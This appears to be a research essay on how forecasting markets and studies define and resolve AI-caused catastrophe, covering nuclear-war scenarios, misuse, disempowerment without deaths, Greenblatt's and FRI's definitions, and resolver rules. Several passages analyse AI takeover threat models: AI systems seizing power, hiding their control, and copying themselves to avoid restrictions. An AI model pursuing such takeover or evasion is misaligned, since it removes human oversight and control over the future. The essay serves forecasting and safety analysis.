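People also make most of the decisions in a war, and AI could affect those decisions in many ways. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a book chapter on military AI, consider whether it could contribute to a catastrophe that kills at least a million people across several regions. They think swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to do so in the near term, because existing weapons of mass destruction are a cheaper way to kill that many people. They see more danger in how AI could interact with nuclear weapons.

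The connection with AI is different in each of these four wars. Assume that each kills a tenth of humanity.

- The false alarm: an AI warning system reports incoming missiles that don't exist, and a president orders a real strike in response.
- The machine launch: a government has given an AI system the authority to launch missiles, and the system launches them although nobody has attacked.
- The hasty advice: during a crisis, AI advisers on both sides recommend striking first, and leaders who would otherwise have talked for days agree within minutes.
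- The race: a country bombs its rival's data centres to stop it from taking the lead in AI, and the war becomes nuclear. No AI system gives advice or fires anything.

The next table gives the most natural reading of each cause clause. No resolver has ruled on such a case.

| Question | False alarm | Machine launch | Hasty advice | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, 1 million deaths or $100 billion | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
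| XPT, fewer than 5,000 people | Probably | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| LEAP, a tenth of humanity | Probably | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Metaculus, Ragnarök question on AI failure | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |
| Manifold, 1,000 deaths by 2035 | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Manifold, Scrooge McDuck's series | Probably | Probably | Unclear | No |
| Manifold, 5% of humans | Probably | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
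| Manifold, $1 billion or 100 lives | Probably | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Manifold, rogue AI | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Metaculus, AI malfunction | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not | No |
| FRI, a million unintended deaths | Unclear | Probably | No | No |

The questions about malfunctions and rogue AI might exclude a nuclear launch by a machine, even though it looks like the easiest case. People have warned for decades against letting machines launch nuclear weapons, so the launch might count as negligence.

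The question on a million unintended deaths has another condition that could exclude the machine launch. Within two years, a panel must judge that the world's response has reduced the chance of a similar disaster in the next three years by less than 10%. If the survivors quickly banned AI from nuclear command, the question could resolve No, even though an AI system had started a nuclear war that nobody wanted. The expert who suggested this question wanted it to capture both a clear harm and an insufficient response.

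The same expert gave "war caused by AI systems" as an example, and the false alarm seems to fit that description. But the president who orders the strike intends to kill people and, as commander of the armed forces, has at least nominal control over the warning system. Taken literally, the rule about intention could exclude this war. A resolver might avoid that by pointing out that the president intended to respond to an attack that never happened.

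Whether AI was necessary for the war also depends on what the government would have used instead. In 1983 a Soviet warning system that relied on satellites and ordinary computers reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty correctly judged that the alarm was false. If an older system like this would have made the same mistake as the AI, AI was not necessary for the war. But it might still have been necessary if it replaced an officer who would have caught the mistake.

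The hasty advice is harder to judge because AI changes how fast leaders decide as well as what they decide. Maas and colleagues note that even AI used for intelligence or logistics could indirectly lead to catastrophe. If the leaders would have gone to war a week later anyway, AI only made the deaths happen sooner, but if a week of talks would have ended the crisis, the war would not have happened without AI. To decide which is true, a resolver would have to estimate how talks that never took place would have ended.

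In the race scenario, countries fight over AI, much as others have fought over oil. The war would not have happened without AI, but people would not say that AI killed the soldiers. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP question describes the event as both "AI-related" and "directly caused by AI", and this war would fit only the first description. The XPT's wording about the "substantial involvement of AI" is no clearer, because it doesn't specify whether AI has to do something or only has to exist.

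LEAP's forecasters seem to have military AI in mind. When they considered how an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage might happen, autonomous or AI-assisted military systems were the most common answer after infrastructure errors and cyberattacks. Deliberate weaponisation of AI ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. So the panel's 62% forecast for that event depends at least partly on counting misuse and war.

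McCaslin and colleagues also have a question about AI in nuclear command itself, but it could resolve Yes without a war. Any one of three conditions is enough. The first is that an official of a nuclear power states, by 2030, that the country plans to include an AI system in its nuclear control or launch procedures. The second is that an official blames a nuclear malfunction or launch on an AI system that the government had built or bought. The third is that AI becomes a main worry among nuclear experts while the US government spends at least 0.1% of GDP on AI, which could happen without AI being used in any nuclear weapons system. The forecast for this question is therefore not a forecast of nuclear war. It can't serve as an upper limit for one either, because a war that began with hasty advice might meet none of the three conditions.

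### One event under two headings

Forecasting series often have separate questions about AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, but a single catastrophe can count under more than one of these headings. The group's pandemic, for example, would also satisfy the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence*, which requires widespread disease from an engineered organism before 2030, whether or not AI helped to engineer it. Similarly, all four wars would count in a question about deaths from nuclear weapons, whatever led to the first launch.

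When headings overlap, adding the probabilities counts some futures twice. For two headings, the correct total is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

If an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance, an engineered pandemic has a 5% chance, and a pandemic that counts as both has a 3% chance, the chance of either is 12%, not 15%.

Metaculus's Ragnarök series shows the problem on a larger scale. It asks what will have caused a global catastrophe if one occurs, with a separate question for each cause. An older set of medians adds up to 132%: 34% for AI, 30% for nuclear war, 27% for biotechnology, 11% for natural pandemics, 6% for climate change or geoengineering, 3% for nanotechnology and 21% for other causes.

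More recent medians are lower for some causes. The Metaculus medians were 25% for AI in June 2026, and 23% for biotechnology and 2.5% for nanotechnology in July 2025. Climate change was at 9% in December 2024. These four add up to 59.5%, down from 70% in the older set. If nuclear war, natural pandemics and everything else still have their earlier combined 62%, the total is still above 100%, at about 122%.

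Double counting is one possible reason for the excess. Another is that the world could suffer more than one catastrophe before 2100, as a commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* points out. A nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060 would be separate catastrophes with different causes. The questions also attract different people, and 468 had answered the one on AI while 222 had answered the one on biotechnology. Someone who comes to the site to forecast AI risk probably thinks AI is more dangerous than the average biotechnology forecaster does.

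Using medians is a less likely explanation. On most of these questions, the higher forecasts are further from the median than the lower ones. For climate change, for example, the middle half of forecasts ran from 2% to 25%, with a median of 9%. When forecasts are spread like this, the median tends to be lower than the mean, so adding medians should usually give a total that is too low.

Forecasts can also leave an event out entirely. If AI forecasters considered the group's pandemic a biological disaster and biotechnology forecasters considered it an AI disaster, neither question would count it. A total of 100% would therefore not prove that every catastrophe had been counted exactly once.

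The XPT's forecasts put a limit on how much this sorting could matter. The superforecasters' median chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% for AI, 0.8% for engineered pathogens and 4% for nuclear weapons. Suppose they counted no AI-designed pathogens under AI. Even if AI played a part in every engineered pandemic, moving them all into the AI category would raise its total only to 2.93%. Moving every nuclear war as well would raise it to 6.93%, more than three times the original figure. By these forecasts, how nuclear wars are classified could matter five times as much as how engineered pandemics are, although discussions of misuse are mostly about pathogens.

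### Whether misuse should count

People who want to know how dangerous AI is have a good reason to count misuse, because a pandemic does the same harm whether or not the AI obeyed its user. Leaving misuse out also hides a risk that AI companies can reduce. The experts in the biological study thought that protecting models against jailbreaking and screening DNA orders would together prevent most of the added danger, but a forecast that excluded deliberate attacks would hardly change if every company adopted these measures. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* reports that technical experts and counter-terrorism professionals in an exercise found an AI-assisted pandemic attack plausible.

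A resolver may also be unable to distinguish misuse from loss of control. An extremist might tell an AI agent to "hurt the government" and be horrified when it releases a pathogen. Or a rogue AI might persuade a terrorist group to release one, in which case both the AI and the humans intended the deaths.

The best reason to exclude misuse is that some forecasts are meant to measure whether people can control AI. A million deaths caused by an AI system acting against its operators' wishes would be evidence that people can't control it, while the same number caused by a system following a murderer's instructions would mostly be evidence about murderers and safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues' superforecasters rated the question on a million unintended deaths as the most informative of 23 questions about whether AI will cause extinction. Part of its value came from the condition about an inadequate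 response, but it would surely be less informative about control if it also counted deliberate attacks.

Excluding weapons that AI only helped design also helps keep a question from becoming trivial once engineers use AI in designing nearly every weapon. Few people would call a conventional bombing a computer disaster just because engineers designed the bomb on a computer.

Both kinds of forecast are useful, and a question writer can get both by asking two nested questions with the same threshold, deadline and resolver. The first would count every catastrophe in which AI was necessary, and the second only those in which nobody in control of the AI intended the deaths. If the same forecasters gave 10% to the first and 6% to the second, their forecast for deliberate harm would be 4%. Existing markets don't allow this subtraction. The market on a million deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2030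 stood at 32%, while Manifold's rogue AI market on a million deaths by 2030 stood at 3% in February 2026. The first market can resolve Yes because of financial damage alone, and its price is about a year older, so nobody can tell how much of the 29-point difference is due to misuse.

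## Loss of human control without deaths

AI systems could take control of the world without killing anyone. Suppose that by 2060 they run every army, power grid, factory and bank, and nobody can switch them off or overrule them. The systems do not aim to hurt people, and eight billion humans live long, healthy and comfortable lives and still elect mayors. But people have permanently lost any say in matters that affect the systems' goals. This is a case of disempowerment, humanity's lasting loss of control over its future.

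Any question with a threshold in deaths would resolve No, whether it requires 50 deaths or a world population below 5,000. A threshold in money might not be met either, because the AI systems could seize assets worth hundreds of trillions of dollars without destroying any of them. For a question about early AI disasters, Rosenberg and colleagues specified that economic damage counts but financial losses, such as a fall in a company's market value, do not. Under a rule like that, the takeover might count as causing no damage.

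Three similar cases are useful for testing definitions:

- The buyout: AI systems gain legal rights, including the right to own property. They work better and more cheaply than people, and within a few decades they own nearly everything without having broken a law.
- The handover: people knowingly and permanently give power to AI systems that share their values, and never regret it.
- The obedient army: AI systems operate all the world's weapons, but they follow the orders of elected governments, which can switch them off.

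Most people would probably say that humans have lost control in the comfortable takeover but not in the obedient army case. They would be more likely to disagree about the buyout and the handover.

### Definitions of existential catastrophe

Researchers who worry about outcomes like these usually talk about "existential catastrophe" instead of deaths. Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. The comfortable takeover seems to fit, since people can no longer choose their future. But if the AI systems then filled the galaxy with happy human lives, someone could argue that humanity had fulfilled its potential, even though humans had not made the decisions.

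In *Concepts of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines the choices involved in defining existential catastrophe. One is whether events must actually turn out badly (an "ex post" definition) or whether it is enough that humanity's prospects have become much worse (an "ex ante" definition). Another is whether to measure those prospects by potential or by expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

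The choice between potential and expected value matters for the comfortable takeover. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 and life under the AI systems is worth 10. Before the takeover, humanity had an even chance of the best future or one worth nothing, so the expected value was 50. After it, people have a one-in-a-thousand chance of regaining control and reaching the best future. If potential means the best future that is still possible, humanity has lost none of it. But the expected value has fallen to

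0.001 × 100 + 0.999 × 10 ≈ 10.1,

a loss of about 80%.

If the AI systems were instead certain to create a future worth 60, the expected value would rise from 50 to 60, even though humans would have lost just as much control. Under this definition, disempowerment is a catastrophe only if the AI systems do worse than humans would have done. A forecaster therefore has to judge both how likely a takeover is and how well humans would have run the world.

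An ex post definition is hard to apply in practice. A resolver in 2100 could see that AI systems were in charge, but couldn't know whether people would regain control in 2300.

The AI Impacts phrase, extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", clearly includes some futures in which nobody dies, but the word "similarly" makes it hard to classify a takeover that leaves people comfortable. Such a takeover is as permanent as extinction and removes all human control, but whether it is as severe depends on whether severity means loss of control or how badly off people are. The researchers whose answers produced the medians of 5% and 10% had to decide for themselves which meaning applied.

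FRI tried to make its definition more precise. In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, an existential catastrophe meant either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse required annual world output below $1 trillion (in 2022 dollars) or a population below one million. In either case, the collapse had to start before 2100 and last continuously for at least a million years.

The comfortable takeover meets none of these conditions. Its population is 8,000 times the limit, and its economy is probably booming. An output of $1 trillion a year, divided among today's 8.3 billion people, is about 33 cents per person per day. One participant realised that such a low output would mean the deaths of at least 85% of people, and lowered a forecast from 0.3% to 0.2%.

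The result could change if AI output didn't count. Rosenberg and colleagues excluded production by AI that humans don't control from another question in the study, on very fast economic growth, but their definition of existential catastrophe doesn't mention such production. If a resolver excluded it there too, world output would include only what people still produced for themselves. People who live on what AI systems give them might produce less than 33 cents' worth a day, in which case the comfortable takeover would count as an economic collapse even if everyone was rich.

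### Greenblatt's objection and Rosenberg's reply

In March 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to FRI's definition in the comments on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*. He thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. In a typical takeover, he expected the economy to grow enormously and the AI systems to keep some humans alive.

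He listed five kinds of takeover that the definition would miss, and they differ a lot in how many people die. In one, AI systems kill hundreds of millions or billions of people while seizing power, then leave the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources. In another, they gain control of an AI company, form a partnership with a powerful country and gradually take it over, and killing large numbers of people would never help them. The third is the buyout. In the fourth, the AI systems keep people alive for their own purposes and may coerce them.

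In the fifth case, AI systems kill nearly everyone but freeze the bodies of fewer than a million people, and later let humanity recover. Questions with a threshold of 10% of humanity would resolve Yes. FRI's definition would not count this case, because the population would not stay below one million for a million years.

Greenblatt acknowledged that people might disagree about how bad the gradual takeover and the buyout are, since everyone now alive could still live a full life with reasonable resources. He counted both because AI systems that don't represent humans' interests would control most of the future.

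Josh Rosenberg of FRI replied that his team had interviewed experts but still had no satisfactory resolution criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia", let alone for Ord's broader definition. Advisers worried about AI thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the problem.

He also mentioned FRI's check using a less extreme outcome, the deaths of more than 60% of humans within five years. The participants most concerned about AI gave this a median probability of 32%, compared with 20% for existential catastrophe. The sceptical participants' medians were 1% and 0.12%. So the two groups still disagreed widely when the outcome didn't require extinction or permanent collapse. But this check also depended on a death toll, so it couldn't show whether the definition had missed takeovers without deaths.

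One participant lowered their probability of an existential catastrophe from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people don't immediately go extinct. They now gave those futures a 10% chance. In FRI's results this participant appears to have become less worried, but they may have considered an AI takeover just as likely as before.

### A test based on what AI systems could do

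Greenblatt suggested one way to define the missing cases, which is to say that humans have lost power when the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture them if they wanted to. Rosenberg thought this was a helpful direction for future questions. The test covers the comfortable takeover because it depends on what the AI systems can do, not whether they do it.

However, someone can be able to kill people without being in control. The obedient army could kill everyone, yet governments still give the orders. The presidents of countries with nuclear weapons can also kill hundreds of millions of people, but nobody concludes that the rest of humanity has permanently lost control of its future. The words "in control" therefore have to exclude the obedient army, but those are the words that needed a definition.

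The test could also miss a loss of control. If two groups of AI systems divided the world between them, and each would defend humans against an attack by the other, neither could easily kill people. This would not count as a takeover under the test, even though humans would decide nothing.

A resolver would have trouble applying the test because it depends on what AI systems could do if they had different goals, and nobody could safely give them those goals to find out. The resolver would need to know which weapons and infrastructure the AI systems controlled and whether people could still stop them. AI systems that had taken over might have good reason to hide this information.

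Greenblatt later added a condition to exclude the handover. The AI systems must either not have been meant as humanity's successors or have turned out to have importantly different goals. The sign of this would be that the people who appointed them regretted not keeping control or not appointing better successors. He called it unfortunate that the definition had to be so complex.

The condition depends on the opinion of the people who appointed the AI systems, which the systems might be able to influence. If the systems persuaded those people that everything was going well, they would have no regrets. The condition also doesn't specify who may appoint the systems. If the heads of three companies gave power to AI systems that served them perfectly, those three people would be satisfied, but everyone else would have lost control without being asked.

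The table applies the definitions to the four cases. For FRI's definition, it assumes that the output of AI systems counts.

| Definition | Comfortable takeover | Buyout | Handover | Obedient army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of deaths | No | No | No | No |
| Ord, potential destroyed | Probably | Unclear | Probably not | No |
| AI Impacts, severe disempowerment | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |
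| FRI, extinction or collapse | No | No | No | No |
| Greenblatt, able to kill | Yes | Probably | Yes | Depends on "in control" |
| Greenblatt, with the condition on successors | Yes | Probably | No | Depends on "in control" |

The definitions a resolver could check most easily classify all four cases the same way. Only the vaguer definitions distinguish the comfortable takeover from the obedient army.

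### How two opposed groups came to look alike

The discussion followed an FRI study of why people disagree about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups read background material, debated online and in calls, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds.

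The debate barely changed the forecasts. The concerned group's median for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' went from 0.10% to 0.12%. But when FRI asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

FRI changed both the outcomes and the deadline, so we can't conclude that the groups largely agree about how dangerous AI is and disagree only about when the danger will come. The broader set had six outcomes: extinction through human misuse of AI, extinction that AI causes on purpose, extinction that it causes by accident, a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level, very low human well-being through misuse, and very low human well-being that no one intended. "Very low" meant that people in the median country rated their lives below 4 out of 10. In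 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

FRI also asked in which period one of these outcomes would occur, which helps to separate the two changes.

| When one of the six outcomes occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group's forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the broader set of outcomes, it was 4.6 times the sceptics' by 2100 and 1.3 times over a thousand years. By this ratio, most of the convergence came from broadening the outcomes.

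Measured in percentage points, however, the longer deadline appears to have done more than the broader outcomes to bring the groups together. The gap between them was about 20 points for existential catastrophe, grew to 27 points with the broader outcomes, and shrank to 10 points only with the longer deadline. Which change had the larger effect therefore depends on how one measures disagreement.

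The thousand-year figures are also imprecise. The sceptics' 30% comes from their median of 70% for none of the outcomes occurring, but adding their medians for the three periods gives almost 40%, nearly the same as the concerned group's 39%. The two results can differ because medians don't have to add up. Each group also had only 11 people, so one or two answers can change a median.

The groups also had different outcomes in mind. The sceptics' medians for the six outcomes by 2100 add up to about 7.6%, of which 6.5 points are for very low well-being and 0.06 points are for extinction. For the concerned group, extinction makes up about two thirds of the corresponding sum. FRI didn't break down the forecasts for later periods by outcome, so nobody can tell how much of the sceptics' 30% is for extinction and how much is for very low well-being that might last only a few years.

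The results are even less informative about disempowerment, because none of the six outcomes requires it. If people in the comfortable takeover rated their lives above 8 out of 10, that scenario would count as the best outcome on FRI's list, in which powerful AI is in wide use, the population hasn't halved and well-being is high. The concerned group gave this outcome a 38% probability. Part of that probability could cover futures that Greenblatt would call existential catastrophes.

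In a separate question, the study's participants gave the year in which they expected to agree that AI had replaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "Never".

If the concerned group gave even odds that AI would become the dominant force by 2045, then they gave at least a 30% chance (50% minus 20%) to futures in which AI becomes the dominant force but causes no existential catastrophe, as FRI defined it, by 2100. This figure is rough because it combines medians, and it includes good futures such as the handover. Greenblatt pointed out that the wording could cover people who follow the advice of trustworthy AI systems or slowly turn into AI themselves. Rosenberg agreed that the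 wording allows for good outcomes and is unclear about humans merging with AI.

### Measurable stand-ins

Another approach is to forecast something that a resolver can count and that might accompany a loss of control. The most detailed example is the "warning shot" question by McCaslin and colleagues, which they call "administrative disempowerment". It resolves Yes if AI systems do any one of five things by 2030:

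- keep at least 1% of a country's people from all or much of their money for a year, or freeze assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for as long;
- prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election;
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for three months, for example by cancelling passports or driving licences;
- restrict more than 10% of a country's people from using the internet, or legal parts of it, for three months;
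- legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year.

McCaslin and colleagues chose these limits with existing restrictions in mind. About 2.5% of voting-age Americans can't vote because of a criminal conviction, for example, so they set the voting threshold at twice that. But in 2019–2020, British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts, more than one for every hundred residents, for reasons linked to possible financial crime. Many of those freezes may have been short, and some people have several accounts. Still, if banks left such decisions to AI, fairly ordinary fraud prevention could come close to the limit.

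The condition about the internet is easier to meet by accident. Suppose a country bans children under 16 from social media, and websites use AI to estimate their visitors' ages. In many countries more than 10% of people are under 16, so the question could resolve Yes within three months, even though humans made the law and could repeal it. A resolver could avoid this result by deciding that the lawmakers, not the AI systems, were responsible for the restriction, but the question doesn't specify how to divide responsibility.

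None of the five conditions covers the comfortable takeover. The AI systems in that scenario have no reason to freeze anyone's bank account, and they can let everybody vote because the elections don't affect anything important. The conditions describe AI that gets in people's way, so a clumsy or cruel takeover would be more likely to meet them, as would a government that uses AI to control its citizens.

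McCaslin and colleagues meant this question as an early warning of extinction, not as a definition of disempowerment. Their eight superforecasters rated it the second most informative of 23 questions. On average, learning the answer would give them 3.55% of the information they would get from knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction. But that average depends heavily on one person, whose figure was 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. In an earlier, quicker round, the same person's figure was 1.8%.

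Another question by McCaslin and colleagues is more directly about control. It resolves Yes if, in 2050, more than 60% of people in the three largest economies agree that one AI system controls the world more than the richest country's government does. A panel of experts would choose the AI system they believe has the most control.

This question could detect the comfortable takeover, provided that people know about it. But an AI system in control might leave presidents formally in charge, and most people would then answer No. The question would also miss a world in which thousands of AI systems shared power and no single one had more control than a government. People might also answer Yes without a takeover, because of a popular conspiracy theory or because the richest country had a weak government.

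The question also resolves Yes if one AI system appears as a keyword in 30% of *New York Times* articles in 2050. This criterion measures fame more than power. A very popular assistant could reach 30% while following its users' instructions exactly, and an AI system that controlled the newspaper could keep its name out of the articles.

A question about power-seeking AI has a different weakness. It counts only attempts to gain power that people notice and resist, which are the most likely to fail. It resolves Yes if developers try to disable an expensive AI system by 2050 after it does something such as taking control of a weapon or copying itself to avoid restrictions. If an AI system took over so smoothly that nobody tried to stop it, the question would resolve No.

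None of these stand-ins tests whether the loss of control is permanent. A resolver can check whether an account stayed frozen for a year, but not whether humans will ever regain control.

### Estimates from 2026

In February 2026, ahead of a summit on existential risk, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and related fields estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more. People who think AI poses little danger rarely attend such events, so the figures reflect the views of a worried community rather than AI experts in general.

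The organisers didn't define disempowerment, although they defined artificial general intelligence in some detail for a question about when it would arrive. Respondents understood disempowerment in different ways. One would not count a future that human preferences still shaped, even if no humans were left. Another counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived. Both would exclude the handover. A third put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and that this might not be bad. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their own time even now.

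Two respondents who both answered 25% could therefore have been forecasting different events. Suppose two others agreed that extinction had a 5% chance and that the comfortable takeover and the handover each had a 10% chance. If one counted all three outcomes and the other excluded the handover, they would answer 25% and 15%.

The wording also doesn't specify whether a takeover by humans using AI would count. In the same survey, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources to go towards preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. In such a state, nearly everyone would lose control of the future, but a few humans would keep it. Some respondents might call that human disempowerment, while others might reserve the term for rule by AI. Greenblatt's test would exclude such a state because the test applies only when AI systems are in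 control.

The survey's 25% matches the figure that FRI's concerned group gave at the start of the 2023 study, but that group was forecasting extinction or collapse. The 2026 wording adds disempowerment, so the same people should give it an equal or higher probability. Because the two figures came from different groups three years apart, the match is not evidence that disempowerment adds nothing to the risk.

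Forecasts of takeover itself better indicate how much the deaths-based questions leave out. In a discussion of the 2026 results, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a 35% chance of AI takeover within ten years. He mostly agreed with Greenblatt's separate estimate that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive on average and had about a 25% chance of leading to extinction. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives about a 9% chance of a takeover that ends in extinction, so a question about extinction would miss roughly 26 of the 35 percentage points.

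A question with a lower death threshold would miss fewer takeovers. If takeovers kill half of humanity on average, at most half of them can kill nobody, because the other half would have to kill everyone to keep the average that high. By these estimates, the chance of a takeover in the next ten years that kills nobody is at most 17.5%.

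## Who decides that AI was the cause

When a question's wording leaves unclear whether a disaster counts, the answer depends on who resolves the question. That could be the question's author, a platform's staff, a panel of experts or a council, and any of them might rely on an official report. They would have different information, and some would have a stake in the answer.

### Authors and platform staff

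On Manifold, the author of a question normally resolves it. James, one of the site's founders, contrasted this in *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold* with older markets, where a core team picks the questions and prioritizes objective criteria. An author knows what they meant and can answer a trader's query the same day. Authors can also ask about things that no official statistic covers, which probably include most AI disasters.

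On Manifold, a question's author decides how it resolves and may also have bet on the outcome. Under the site's guide for moderators, the author's ruling on an unclear case stands if it is "defensible, even if poorly". If the author gains a lot from such a ruling, moderators give a warning and the benefit of the doubt the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. This leniency could apply to a market on AI catastrophe if its author has never misruled before.

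Authors also lose interest, and few will still be answering comments in 2100, when some of these markets close. If the author is inactive and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must agree unanimously on one reading or cancel the market. So a few moderators whom the traders have never heard of are quite likely to resolve a long market.

Metaculus administrators resolve every public question, so forecasters don't depend on one author's memory or honesty. Metaculus can correct a wrong resolution, and if a question's data source disappears, administrators try to find an equivalent. They are cautious about clarifying an open question because changing its meaning is unfair to people who have already forecast. They mostly do it soon after the question opens, when its criteria conflict, or when they can add detail without changing the meaning much.

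The drawback of this caution is that administrators may leave hard cases, which most need a decision, without a Yes or No. If AI's role in a disaster were unclear, the question could resolve as Ambiguous, and nobody's forecast would be scored. Metaculus also acknowledges that a heavy burden of proof makes a question more likely to resolve No.

### Panels, surveys and councils

FRI's questions often leave the decision to experts and specify how many of them must agree. One question by McCaslin and colleagues requires at least 60% of a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists to agree that people could create a pathogen that threatens human extinction within 70 years. At least 30% must also agree that such a pathogen could probably be made for under $5 million. A panel can weigh technical evidence that a market's author couldn't follow.

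The choice of panel members can decide the answer, though. Suppose 55% of all experts think AI caused a disaster, and the question requires 60% of a panel of ten to agree. A panel drawn at random would reach the threshold about half the time, even though experts as a whole fall short of it. An organiser who chose the members could make reaching it much more or less likely.

Some of the study's questions rely on the judgment of particular people. One resolves Yes if Joseph Carlsmith says he is at least 90% confident that an AI system meeting his own definition of a dangerous type exists. He is the best judge of what he meant, but he could change his mind. Another relies on a survey of the heads of safety teams at four organisations, three of which (OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind) develop AI. They would estimate how likely today's training methods would be to cause extinction if someone used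 them to build AI as capable as people. They know the systems well, but a high estimate would be awkward for their employers.

Metaculus uses "Resolution Councils" for questions that could be among the most important 1% on its site. A council is a person or group, named in the resolution criteria, whose ruling is final. This makes an Ambiguous resolution less likely, and Metaculus can replace a member who is unavailable. But without precedents, forecasters have little idea how a council will rule. A standing council that ruled on many AI incidents could publish its reasons, so forecasters would know how it had treated a small accident before predicting its ruling on a large one.

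### Rules clarified after trading has begun

Polymarket, where people bet with cryptocurrency, has much more experience with disputed rulings than the sites with questions about AI catastrophe. Someone proposes an answer, which becomes final unless someone else challenges it. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) explains that disputes go to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA, and that large holders can sway the result. Nine accounts control more than half of the tokens used in these votes, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem*. A voter who also held shares in the disputed market would be ruling on their own bet.

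In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposed answers, or only about 1%. This low rate is reassuring for questions about elections and football matches, but less so for whether AI caused a war, which is much harder to decide than who won a match.

Clarifications usually come earlier than disputes. Nechepurenko matched clarifications to requests for a ruling and found 1,711 pairs. In 1,426 of them, or 83%, the clarification came after the request was created but before anyone proposed an answer. Polymarket normally creates the request when it sets up a market, so people could probably trade on the old wording before the clarification came.

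A clarification can also come after the event. In January 2026, US special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that killed 75 people. Quartz reported that Polymarket then announced this was not an "invasion", because the contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". The price fell below 5% on a question that had attracted more than $10.5 million in bets. Traders could disagree about who had won even if they agreed about what the soldiers had done.

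### Forecasting the ruling

Since forecasters are scored on the resolution, they have to predict the ruling as well as the event:

P(Yes) = P(clear case) + P(disputed case) × P(resolver rules Yes, given a disputed case).

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe that AI clearly caused and a 10% chance of one in which its role is disputed. If the resolver would count the disputed case half the time, the forecast should be

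5% + 10% × 0.5 = 10%.

Half of that 10% comes from how the forecaster expects the resolver to read the rules. With the same beliefs about AI, a forecaster would give as little as 5% if they expected a strict resolver and as much as 15% if they expected a lenient one. If the question's author announced halfway through that disputed cases count, the forecast should rise from 10% to 15% without any news about AI.

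If Metaculus instead cancelled every disputed question by resolving it as Ambiguous, a forecaster should consider only the other 90% of futures. The best forecast would then be 5/90, or about 5.6%, even though the chance of a catastrophe involving AI would still be 15%.

### Attribution rules written in advance

One way to make rulings more predictable is to write detailed rules before anything happens. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* does this for a narrower question, which is who built the AI system that caused extinction. (Nobody would be left to collect, so the market is mainly interesting for its rules.)

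Under the basic rule, responsibility falls on whoever developed the AI system "most causally responsible" for the catastrophe. If that system improved itself or was created by another AI system, responsibility goes back to the organisation that made the last human-designed system in the chain. Suppose a company's engineers build system A, A designs B, and B designs C, which kills everyone. The company is responsible for C, although its engineers designed only A.

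This closes a loophole, but it needs a clear line between human and AI design. If engineers set the goals for B and A did the rest of the design work, either A or B could count as the last human-designed system. Which one counts matters if A came from one company and the engineers worked for another.

When people modify an existing model, a different rule assigns responsibility to whoever made the final version that "materially enabled" extinction, not necessarily to the maker of the original. So a company that releases a model may escape responsibility if outsiders retrain it, but not if the model retrains itself. If outsiders start a process in which the model retrains itself, both rules seem to apply.

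If people use an AI system as a tool, its builder is responsible unless the system played only a trivial role. Under this rule, the company that built the AI would be responsible for the pandemic that a small group engineered with it. But "a terrorist or rogue actor using open-source tools" is also a possible answer, and a trader might expect that one to win.

When several systems cause extinction together, the market names every organisation whose system was a necessary contributor. Read literally, this rule would name nobody if two companies' systems each released a pathogen that would have killed everyone by itself, because neither system would have been necessary.

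The first rule refers to one organisation, but a clarification in April 2026 allowed several answers to resolve Yes. When asked how many, the creator replied "many". The displayed prices, which include 55% for Anthropic and 48% for OpenAI, add up to 365%, so taken literally, traders expect between three and four correct answers. That estimate is weak evidence because the market has only nine traders, but readers would need to know about the clarification to interpret the prices at all.

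### The strike on a school in Minab

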